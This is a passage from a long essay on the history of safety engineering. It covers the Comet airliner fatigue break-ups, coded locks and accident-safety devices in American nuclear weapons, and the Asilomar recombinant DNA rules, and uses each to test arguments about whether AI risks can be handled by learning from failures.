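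The section survived double the normal pressure because the alloy stretches before it breaks. The metal at the corners stretched permanently and passed some of its load to the metal around it. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back to its original size and squeezed the stretched part. Afterwards, at normal pressure, the corners were under less tension than those of a new aircraft, so they resisted fatigue for much longer. No Comet in airline service had been overloaded this way.

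| Cabin | Overloaded to twice working pressure? | Pressurisations |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front test section | Yes | About 18,000 before failure |
| Farnborough tank aircraft | No | 3,060 before failure |
| Elba aircraft | No | 1,290 before the accident |
| Naples aircraft | No | 900 before the accident |

The overload may not explain the whole gap. The test section also had a stiff wall closing its open end, close to the windows, which changed the stresses around them. The 1953 test therefore measured the life of a section that differed from the cabins in service. De Havilland had gone beyond the legal minimum for the sake of safety. If it had stopped at 1⅓ times the working pressure, the later fatigue test would probably have revealed the weakness. Robert Harper, the company's chief structural engineer, knew that an overload might lengthen the section's life, but he thought 18,000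 loadings left enough room for error. The court found this reasonable given what engineers knew in 1953, and blamed nobody.

### What changed

In February 1955 the transport minister told Parliament that the government accepted all the court's recommendations, including more stress measurement and more research on pressure cabins. Asked whether pressurised aircraft would now need a tank test, he said they generally would (Hansard, 1955). A British rule of July 1956 required a repeated loading test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. Later versions of the Comet had rounder windows, and the Comet 4 began airline service four years after the grounding. The original model did not return to the airlines because the changes it needed would, according to the minister, have been extensive and costly.

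Designers also changed their general approach. De Havilland had given the Comet a "safe life", the number of flights that tests and calculations showed it should complete without failing. Boeing and other rivals designed their first jets to be "fail-safe", with other parts to carry the load if one failed and barriers to stop cracks from spreading. Today's "damage tolerant" standards draw on both ideas and require a cracked structure to stay safe until the next inspection, when the crack should be found. Fatigue still caused accidents. A Boeing 707 lost part of its tail in 1977, and an 18-foot section of a Boeing 737's cabin tore off over Hawaii in 1988.

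### Seventy years of improvement, and the 737 MAX

BOAC's Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours by April 1954. Three of them had broken up in the air, including one near Calcutta in May 1953. That break-up killed 43 people, and an Indian inquiry blamed it on a storm. If the fleet's flights averaged just under three hours, as the Elba aircraft's did, about one in 3,000 ended in a break-up. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million.

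The risk of dying on a flight fell gradually. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated it at one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a nearly fortyfold improvement. Individual years still vary. In 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash in Ahmedabad killed 260. Accident investigation contributed to the long-term improvement by showing engineers and regulators which problems to work on, though better engines, radar and pilot training also contributed.

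This experience did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX disasters. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people.

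The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months.

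The MAX partly supports LeCun, because an assessment made in advance relied on an assumption about pilots that proved false in real flights. But engineers had long known not to let a single sensor control something dangerous. And although investigators quickly identified the faulty system after the first crash, the second crash still happened.

### Where the turbojet comparison holds and where it fails

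LeCun is right that the detailed knowledge came from building aircraft. Nobody in 1930 could have written the 1956 rule about using a fresh cabin. Someone who worried about turbojets then would probably have thought about engines, and the Comet's engines did not cause the Elba accident. De Havilland's designers did not trust any method of calculating the peak stress at a window corner. Even experiments could mislead if they were too simple. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports tests on another Comet cabin and concludes that earlier work on flat metal sheets was unrealistic because no air pressed outwards on the sheets.

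The general hazard was known, however. Engineers had studied metal fatigue for about a century, and counsel at the inquiry could cite a 1948 Nevil Shute novel about an airliner lost to it. The decisive experiment needed a complete Comet, but not a crashed one. De Havilland could have tested a cabin in a tank before the Comet carried paying passengers, but the accidents gave people a reason to do it.

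Learning from accidents works only if enough people survive to apply the lesson. After the Comet disasters, the rest of the world could ground the aircraft and try again. Critics of LeCun doubt that a failure of very capable AI would allow this. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a powerful system given the wrong goal could have "an irreversible impact on humanity". LeCun's belief in gradual progress is an answer to this, since small failures would then come before large ones. But the Comet is a poor example of gradual progress, because it doubled the usual cruising height and raised the cabin pressure by half in a single design.

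Engineers must also be able to tell that a failure is coming, or at least that it has happened. Atkinson and colleagues had stripped the paint from their Comet and knew where to look, but by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of the metal's life had gone. Airline inspectors would have had little chance of finding such a crack in time.

Investigators then have to identify the cause. After Elba, a committee of experts considered a long list of possible causes, but its fixes did not address the real one. The wreck near Naples lay about 3,300 feet down. If the Elba aircraft had fallen there too, the court would have had to rely mostly on the tank test, which Tye thought insufficient by itself. The official cause of the Calcutta accident is still the storm, though the FAA includes that accident in the same series of break-ups.

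The turbojet is also a problematic example because it is a technology that became safe. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, LeCun compared fears about AI to resistance to the printing press, and said that email had brought spam and scams, which people then fixed, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The turbojet, the printing press and email all turned out well enough to remain in use. People who warned against carrying passengers in hydrogen airships were right, and the airship now rarely appears in such lists. If the sample contains only technologies that became safe, earlier warnings will always look exaggerated. A list of successes therefore cannot show that AI is safe, although this is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Such a list also leaves open whether early research can help, as people working on AI alignment before the systems existed hoped it would.

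The Comet gives some support to the anticipation doubt, because designers knew about fatigue in general but did not foresee the danger to cabins until passengers were already flying. It supports the performance doubt much more strongly, because de Havilland ran a demanding safety test and the result made it falsely confident. The evidence on application is mixed, since manufacturers could build safer cabins into new aircraft but retrofitting the first Comets was too expensive. The case counts against the adoption doubt, because de Havilland voluntarily exceeded the rules and BOAC stopped flying the Comet without being ordered to, although Boeing's conduct with the MAX supports that doubt. Neither case shows whether people can learn from a failure that leaves no chance to try again.

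## Safety devices in American nuclear weapons

Nobody wanted to learn about nuclear weapon safety from disasters, as the Comet's makers had learned about aircraft safety from two crashes, because the first accidental nuclear explosion might have destroyed a city or started a war. Less serious accidents did give some warning. Plummer and Greenwood report in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that 32 accidents involved American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and that none caused even a partial nuclear explosion.

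Plummer and Greenwood worked at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which is responsible for the overall safety of American warheads. Sandia and two other government laboratories developed the weapons, but the armed services set the requirements for each weapon and kept it once it was finished. A safeguard from the laboratories was therefore of no use until the services accepted it.

### Always and never

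Weapons engineers say a nuclear weapon should "always" work when the president orders its use and "never" explode at any other time. These demands conflict because most safety devices are extra parts that must work before the weapon can. For example, a safety switch that sticks once in a hundred times would disable about ten missiles in a force of 1,000.

The conflict mostly did not arise with the first bombs. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb during the flight to the target. When a bomber carrying one of these weapons crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, the capsule was not in the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. But planners came to fear a surprise attack that would leave no time to assemble the weapons, and nobody could insert a capsule into a missile in flight. By the late 1950s the laboratories were building weapons with the nuclear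 material sealed inside, ready for immediate use.

The military had a further reason to dislike anything that might delay a launch. According to Blair's (2014) review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, secret studies found that a few Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending orders. After such an attack, a weapon that needed a code from Washington would be useless. President Eisenhower had agreed in December 1959 that senior commanders could use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach him.

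### Coded locks

Szilárd's early warnings were about who would build the bomb first. By the late 1950s people also worried that a weapon might be set off by accident or without authorisation. Fred Iklé worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. His October 1958 paper, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors. These sensors keep a warhead from arming until they detect the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

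The services adopted the sensors fairly quickly, although the engineers presented them tactlessly. Sandia's staff called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. Even so, the laboratories were adding sensors to existing weapons between 1959 and 1961, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) by William Stevens, a Sandia engineer who later ran its nuclear safety department. The sensors probably met less resistance than locks because they required no action from the crew.

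A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. When the Sandia engineer Jack Howard demonstrated a prototype, the military replied that it was an interesting solution to a problem they didn't have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They had a point, since even if the lock works perfectly, a commander without the code can't arm the weapon.

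The government adopted the locks because American weapons were stationed in Europe, some of them in the hands of allied forces. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, writes that they were meant to stop enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies, and that allies were the original reason for them. A memorandum of 22 May 1962, included in the Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), offered President Kennedy several ways to install the locks. In June he ordered them for the weapons in Europe, and his science adviser Jerome Wiesner drew up a crash programme.

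The order covered only Europe, and the locks spread slowly elsewhere. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that several kinds of battlefield weapon still had no locks. doc.surf's encyclopaedia entry *Permissive action link* reports that the services took another two years to finish fitting them. In 1981 just over half of all American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks, and the last of these remained until 1987. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, resisted locks in its bombs for almost twenty years.

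The Navy never accepted the same arrangement for its missile submarines. In the 1950s it had used a removable part on some weapons, which a local commander kept until it was time to fire, but it considered the delay intolerable for submarine missiles. A safety review of one Polaris missile later found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch it without permission, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a panel of physicists reported that a submarine crew could still physically launch its missiles without any information from outside, although its orders had to come from outside. The panel praised the Navy's other controls but suggested reviewing this one.

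Someone also has to decide who keeps the codes, and better engineering cannot remove that choice. Elliott (2005) explains the tradeoff in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*. If only one headquarters has the codes, an enemy can disable the whole arsenal by destroying that headquarters. If many junior officers have them, leaks and misuse are more likely.

### Were the missile codes all zeros?

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had arranged for locks on all the Minuteman missiles, the main land-based force. Blair (2004), a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes to 00000000 so that the locks would not slow a launch, and that all the crews knew it. By his account, the codes stayed that way until 1977.

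After press reports revived the claim that crews had used a code of eight zeros to enable Minuteman missiles, members of Congress asked whether it was true. The Air Force replied that crews had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the eight dials on the unlocking panel would normally be set to 00000000. Its launch checklist includes a step for turning a switch beside the dials but none for entering a code. A step for entering a code first appears in the manual of March 1978. Between those dates, the Strategic Air Command replaced the panels with ones that needed a code sent with the launch order. The command's official history for 1977 describes this as removing the code from the launch centres. The command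 wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. This meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed another way to stop the officer who was awake from launching alone.

Other writers think the story makes the missiles sound less protected than they were. HuffPost, citing the Air Force's museum, pointed out that crews also had to open safes, verify orders and turn their keys at the same time. Bellovin objected in a 2004 mailing-list post, *The secret code is 00000000*, that PALs were meant to protect weapons from capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. He was still not surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction could stop it from using its weapons.

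The documents support Blair's main point that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles. They do not show that one officer could have launched a missile alone, since the rule requiring two people still applied. Blair says, however, that crews had violated that rule for years by sleeping on duty. Part of the disagreement may be about whether a number that everyone knows and nobody has to enter counts as a code. Either way, knowing that the equipment had a lock was not enough to judge how much protection it gave.

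### Three bomber crashes

Locks guard against people misusing a bomb, but a fire or a fall can also set one off. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out, each with the explosive power of about four million tons of TNT. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through the normal steps towards arming. A single switch in its "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which published two of Sandia's reports on the crash. Charlie Burks, another Sandia engineer, said that the same kind of switch had moved by accident in about thirty other incidents.

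In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above Palomares in Spain. Of its four bombs, one landed safely and another fell into the sea, where the search took about 80 days. The ordinary explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. Workers shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States. Two years later a B-52 with four bombs crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, an air base in Greenland. The explosive in all four went off, again without a nuclear explosion. Iklé, who later became a senior Pentagon official, thought a nuclear blast at such an important base would have brought the United States very close to an accidental war.

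At the time, the Air Force kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. It ended those flights the day after the Thule crash (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). Both of the worst plutonium spills had happened during such flights, and ending the flights required a change of procedure but no new technology.

Weapon designers could not list every danger in advance. In December 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons caught fire after an accident on an icy runway in Indiana. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination the designers had not considered.

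### The 1968 limits

For years weapons designers had promised that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was no more than one in a million. When Stevens took charge of Sandia's new safety department in 1968, he found little evidence for the figure. He also noticed that it had no unit, so it could have meant one in a million per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile.

If the one-in-a-million figure applied to each weapon, the risk for the whole arsenal was much higher. The United States had about 10,000 weapons, so the chance that at least one would explode was about 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 100.

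In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits with proper units. They applied to a weapon that had not yet received the signal that begins arming:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion (1 in 10⁹) over the warhead's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash, it must not exceed one in a million (1 in 10⁶) for each warhead in each accident.

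With the same 10,000 weapons, the first limit allows a chance of about one in 100,000 that any of them will ever explode in normal conditions. The chance allowed by the second limit depends on how many weapons are involved in accidents. If all 32 accidents had involved four weapons each, as Palomares and Thule did, there would have been 128 exposures, and the limit would have allowed a total chance of an explosion of about one in 8,000.

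A month later Walske set a further limit. If a weapon's ordinary explosive went off at one point, as it might after a blow, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT had to be below one in a million. The warhead's basic design had to meet this limit without a special safety mechanism in the nuclear part.

Engineers could not show from accident records that a weapon met such limits, so they needed another approach. According to Schlosser, 23 weapons had been through fires by then without a nuclear explosion. Even if the chance of an explosion had been 12% per fire, there would have been about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 23 fires. To establish with the same confidence that the chance was no higher than one in a million, engineers would need about three million fires without an explosion.

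### Designing for accidents nobody can predict

Sandia set up a group under the engineer Stan Spray to burn, crush and bake weapon parts. Earlier designers had assumed that some kinds of damage would make a weapon safe, because a short circuit would disable it and a fire would melt solder and break the connection. Spray's group found that a charred circuit board, normally an insulator, could conduct electricity, and that melted solder could flow back and reconnect wires. Plummer and Greenwood write that the basic mistake had been to rely on damage from the accident as a safety device.

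By 1972 Sandia had worked out a better approach, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It rests on three principles.

Isolation means surrounding the parts that set off the weapon with a barrier against outside energy. A complete barrier would make the weapon safe but unusable, so the barrier needs an opening. A sturdy switch called a strong link blocks that opening and should keep it blocked through fires, blows and electrical faults.

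Incompatibility means that the strong link should open only in response to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Ordinary electrical power is a poor choice because damaged wiring can easily supply it. Engineers therefore use a unique signal, a complicated pattern that works like the combination of a lock. Weapons normally have two strong links. One needs a signal that shows a human decision to use the weapon, and the other responds to the conditions of the weapon's flight to its target.

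Inoperability deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. Designers choose a part the weapon needs in order to explode, called the weak link, and make it fail early. In a fuel fire, the weak link melts and permanently disables the weapon while the strong links are still intact. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to give way long before the heat damages the metal around it.

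The two strong links also make the 1968 limit easier to check. Testing whether a single switch fails in fewer than one accident in a million would take far more switches than the laboratories would ever build. If each of two switches fails in fewer than one accident in 1,000, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is below one in a million. But if one accident in 10,000 defeated both, the risk would be about 100 times the limit. The designers use two different kinds of mechanism so that the same fault is less likely to affect both.

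The engineers designed the weapon to fail safely across a very wide range of conditions, so they did not have to foresee the icy runway or work out the exact temperature of a crash. Like the firefighters in Nordmann's example, they prepared for surprises without predicting them. They did need to understand how the parts behaved under stress, and they learned this by destroying real parts.

The physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, who made up the 1990 panel, wrote in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990) that nobody can confirm a risk of one in a million for every possible accident. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that the danger of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater for some existing warheads than people had believed.

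### Peurifoy's campaign

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He had not known about many of the accidents because he had lacked access to the records. When he read them, he said, "it scared the hell out of me." He required every new weapon design to use the enhanced safety system and wanted the services to fix or retire the older weapons.

The first resistance came from inside Sandia. When Peurifoy's group briefed its managers in February 1974, some objected that a retrofit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also argued that new weapons would replace the old ones and that the project would take money from research. Later that year Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, put the warning in a letter, in which he recommended retiring or retrofitting seven types of weapon carried by aircraft. Stevens described the response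 from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission as "mostly delaying actions", which were usually further studies.

The engineers then traveled to present their evidence, showing officials a board of weapon parts that they had burned and crushed. Donald Cotter, by then a senior Pentagon official, reacted angrily to one of these briefings. He and others took it as an attack on how they managed the stockpile. Stevens estimated that the engineers had briefed about 5,000 people by 1990, roughly a third of them from outside Sandia.

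Peurifoy had far more success with new weapons. No new bomb or warhead could enter the stockpile without his signature, and he refused to sign for any that lacked the safety devices. The first bomb with the full system entered service in 1977, five years after Sandia finished the design. When the Strategic Air Command finally agreed to coded locks, its bombers needed new control boxes, which Sandia was to build. Peurifoy took the opportunity to have the unique-signal equipment quietly put in the same boxes.

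He could not force changes to weapons the services already had. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to some retrofits, provided they did not take money from new weapons. Retrofitting of the Mark 28, one of the most common bombs, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. In 1985 a presidential task group called it "distressing" that modifications had not begun until 1984.

A fire in September 1980 showed the danger of waiting to adopt safety devices. A B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told senators in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

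That year Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, led a review for the Energy Department, which by then oversaw the laboratories. He concentrated on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile without the new devices. Bombers on alert still carried about 1,000 of these missiles. Moe's panel concluded that attention to safety had declined, and he briefed officials at both departments with little effect.

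In spring 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia and heard Peurifoy's case. Glenn raised it with Energy Secretary James Watkins, who called Moe in for a briefing and then spoke to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. The first result was another study. In May 1990 Congress held hearings and the *Washington Post* published a series of articles on the danger. On 8 June Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers, and in December he made the ban on carrying it in peacetime permanent. That same month, Drell's panel reported that the enhanced safety system was relatively simple and inexpensive, and that there was no technical reason for further delay in fitting it to the whole stockpile.

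The table includes one more safeguard, insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident and would probably have kept the plutonium from scattering at Palomares.

| Safeguard | Starting point | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Kennedy's order, 1962 | All tactical weapons by about 1976; last mechanical locks replaced in 1987 |
| Enhanced detonation safety | Design complete, 1972 | First weapon in 1977; 52% of the stockpile in 1990 |
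| Insensitive high explosive | Laboratories recommend it, 1972 | First weapon in 1979; 25% of the stockpile in 1990 |

### The military's reasons

The services had seen safety devices disable weapons. The batteries in some early coded locks tended to run down without warning, and nobody could then unlock the weapon.

The W-47, the warhead on the Navy's Polaris submarine missiles, had a worse problem. Its safety mechanism was a wire that absorbed neutrons and so prevented a chain reaction. Arming the warhead meant pulling the wire out, but Elliott explains that the wire became brittle with age and could break, leaving part of it inside. By the mid-1960s there was, in the words of one assessment, "almost zero confidence" that the warhead would work as intended. The Livermore laboratory, which had designed the mechanism, spent four years trying and failing to fix it, and the Navy had to have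 all the warheads replaced or rebuilt. During that time, a safeguard may have made a large part of the American deterrent useless. Walske's 1968 rule against special mechanisms in the nuclear part of a weapon excluded designs of this kind.

Money was another reason. Peurifoy estimated that a retrofit would cost about $100,000 per weapon, and the government's budget office estimated $360 million for the Air Force's two most common bombs. The Pentagon's nuclear agency warned that paying for retrofits would probably reduce the funds for future weapons. According to Peurifoy, the Air Force supported safety devices as long as they didn't require changes to its aircraft, more work for its crews or any of its own money.

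Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the usual kind, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 the Navy was choosing a warhead for its new Trident II missile, which was to carry eight. According to Drell and his colleagues, using the safer explosive would have required slightly less powerful warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. The Navy kept the usual explosive because it judged that the safety benefit was minor for missiles that spent their time in isolated bases and at sea.

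The officers could also argue that serious accidents had become rare. Thirty-one happened between 1950 and 1968 and only one afterwards, a missile explosion in Arkansas in 1980 that left the warhead intact. The Air Force had improved its firefighting and expected to retire the older weapons soon. These were reasonable grounds for waiting in any single year, but the officers could repeat them every year, and the SRAM-A stayed on alert for 16 years after the Fowler letter.

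The way safety reviews were organised made it easier to wait. The House Armed Services Committee's panel pointed out that the service that used a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety. The officer responsible for bringing safety problems to the top nuclear council was a one-star admiral, and some members of his committee outranked him. The panel wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that officials would have to show that a weapon was safe before approving it.

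Even then, the stockpile took time to change. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons still lacked strong links that responded to a unique signal, and often had no room for them. In 2012 Peurifoy wrote that every type of weapon in the stockpile met the 1968 limits.

This history mostly counts against the anticipation doubt. Iklé proposed locks and sensors years before they were in general use, and the engineers of 1972 found a way to protect weapons in accidents they could not foresee, although both worked on weapons that already existed. The evidence on the application doubt is mixed, because the enhanced safety system was cheap to include in new weapons but expensive to retrofit, and the W-47's mechanism nearly ruined the warhead. The case strongly supports the adoption doubt for weapons already in service, which went without the finished design for up to 18 years, though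 new weapons had it within five. The W-47 and the Minuteman locks also support the performance doubt. The enhanced safety system is largely untested in use, because the worst accidents had almost ceased before any weapon had it.

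## The 1975 Asilomar rules for recombinant DNA

In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA, a technique that was only a few years old. Nobody had observed the hazard they were guarding against, so they had no accidents to learn from, unlike weapons engineers, who could study bombs that had burned or fallen out of aircraft.

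### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that joins pieces from different organisms. When a biologist puts this DNA into a bacterium, the cell copies it each time it divides, so a flask of bacteria soon holds billions of copies of the foreign gene. Biologists can study the gene or use the bacteria to make a useful protein such as insulin. But the usual host was *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), which also lives in the human gut.

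Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, and to put the result into E. coli. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. One of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and colonise people. According to recollections gathered in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Berg was annoyed, but most of the colleagues he consulted agreed with Pollack. They thought the danger was small but could not argue that it was zero. Berg's group made the hybrid molecule in 1972 but never put it into bacteria. Pollack later admitted that he was free to worry because his career did not depend on the technique.

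Scientists imagined many other accidents. Bacteria might acquire the gene for botulinum toxin, or pass antibiotic resistance to dangerous germs. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, suggested that gut bacteria able to digest cellulose would destroy the roughage in people's diets and cause bowel disease. The committee that proposed the moratorium wrote in 1974 that the properties of the new DNA "cannot be completely predicted in advance" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

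### From one cancelled experiment to national rules

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about a method that used enzymes to cut DNA at particular points and was much easier than Berg's. Berg's experiment had taken unusual skill, but Berg later said a school class could do the new kind. The audience voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and by a smaller majority to publish the request. But when Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen put a sentence about possible biohazards into a draft paper that year, a reviewer called it "ridiculous" and they took it out.

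The academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from tumour viruses. For animal DNA in general, it asked only for care. David Baltimore, a virologist on the committee, said that the arguments about animal DNA were more convoluted and that taking a strong position on it would have made the whole statement harder to accept.

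The moratorium was partly meant to allow time for a conference. The participants at Asilomar included more than 50 scientists from outside the United States and about 15 journalists. The organisers decided not to hold a vote on their statement because they expected to lose. On the last evening, several lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what could happen to researchers and their institutions if the work harmed anyone. Berg recalled that some of the scientists "blanched". The next day the biologist Sydney Brenner insisted on a vote after all, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the statement.

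*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reprints part of that statement. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers, with strict standards at first and looser ones as knowledge improved. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do in any existing laboratory.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into detailed rules. Its advisory committee on recombinant DNA first met on 28 February 1975, within days of the conference. When the committee produced a draft that summer, 48 biologists petitioned against it because they thought it weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. The NIH issued the final version on 23 June 1976 and has since changed it nearly 30 times, dropping most of the restrictions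 as experiments went on without causing harm. Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer wrote in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them.

### Physical and biological containment

According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference adopted two principles: scientists should plan containment as part of the experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

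Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. *CRISPR as agent* describes four levels that the participants defined. The NIH labelled its own four levels P1 to P4. P1 was good practice in an ordinary laboratory. At P3, air had to flow into the room so that organisms would not drift out. At P4, researchers worked through gloves in sealed cabinets, in a building with airlocks and filtered exhaust air.

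Biological containment means using a host so weak that it should die if it gets out. Brenner brought the idea to Asilomar, and Berg thought it changed many minds because it gave the scientists a way to do their experiments with much less chance of an escape. Curtiss then built the first approved host, a strain of E. coli called chi-1776. He disabled genes that the bacterium needed to make certain essential substances, including one that it uses to build its cell wall. Researchers supplied these substances in the laboratory, but in a sewer the cells were supposed to run out of them and die.

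The NIH's 1976 rules required that DNA inserted into such hosts survive in no more than one cell in 100 million under conditions meant to imitate the natural environment. The standard covered the DNA as well as the cell because a dying bacterium can pass genes to a healthier one.

A litre of dense culture may contain about a trillion (10¹²) cells. If someone poured it down the drain, the standard of one in 100 million would allow the inserted DNA to survive in about 10,000 of them (10¹² ÷ 10⁸). This was a realistic accident, because many of the scientists entering the field were biochemists with no training in handling germs. Berg remembered microbiologists' horror at seeing students pour gallons of live culture into the sink. The weakened host therefore worked best as a supplement to careful laboratory practice.

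The host also had a weakness that its designers had underestimated. The geneticist George Church told Grace that his group had repeated some of the early tests on bacteria disabled in this way. Ordinary E. coli makes the substances that the disabled strains lack, and when the group broke open ordinary cells next to disabled ones, the disabled cells fed on the contents and survived. Dead E. coli is common in guts and sewers, so the disabled strain might find what it needs there. As with the Comet's cabin, the result depended on how closely the test matched real conditions. Church was developing a rival method, so he had a reason to look for faults in the old one, but the experiment is easy to understand and bears directly on how the safeguard was supposed to work.

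Biologists still use this approach. A 2026 review, *Engineered Escherichia coli as a microbial cell factory for intracellular protein delivery*, describes it as one of the most robust and widely used ways to contain engineered E. coli. Newer strains depend on artificial amino acids not found in natural bacteria, and their developers detected no escapes.

### Why compliance was easy

Grace found that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many disliked it, and that companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily. Both findings rest mainly on the organisers' memories. Baltimore said that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation. Berg agreed, and thought companies were more careful than almost any university. Universities did have lapses. In 1977, for example, researchers in San Francisco copying the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

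The field was small, which made agreement easier, and its funders had great power over it. Baltimore estimated that the NIH provided more than 90% of research money at the time, and an institution that broke the rules could lose its grants. Two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to require the same precautions. The funders' power explains why university scientists obeyed the rules after 1976, but not why they kept the moratorium, which no one enforced.

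Fear of outside control probably mattered from the beginning. Brenner warned repeatedly at Asilomar that if the scientists did nothing, the government would step in. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did ban recombinant DNA research for several months, and some members of Congress wanted a national ban. Berg remembered a senator from Arkansas calling it the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country. Congress never passed a law, which Berg attributed to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its sale of shares. After that, a ban would have meant giving up a promising industry.

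Companies had other reasons to comply. People living near their laboratories and factories might have picketed them, and the companies could afford secure buildings. They also had little to give up at first, because for five or ten years most corporate laboratories employed nobody who knew the technique.

The rules were a modest burden. Church said that they were "not very hard" to follow and led people to build slightly fancier facilities. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, complained of a delay of about two years. Even before the moratorium, some scientists thought caution would hinder research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, so researchers ought to accept some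 risk.

### A safeguard without a hazard

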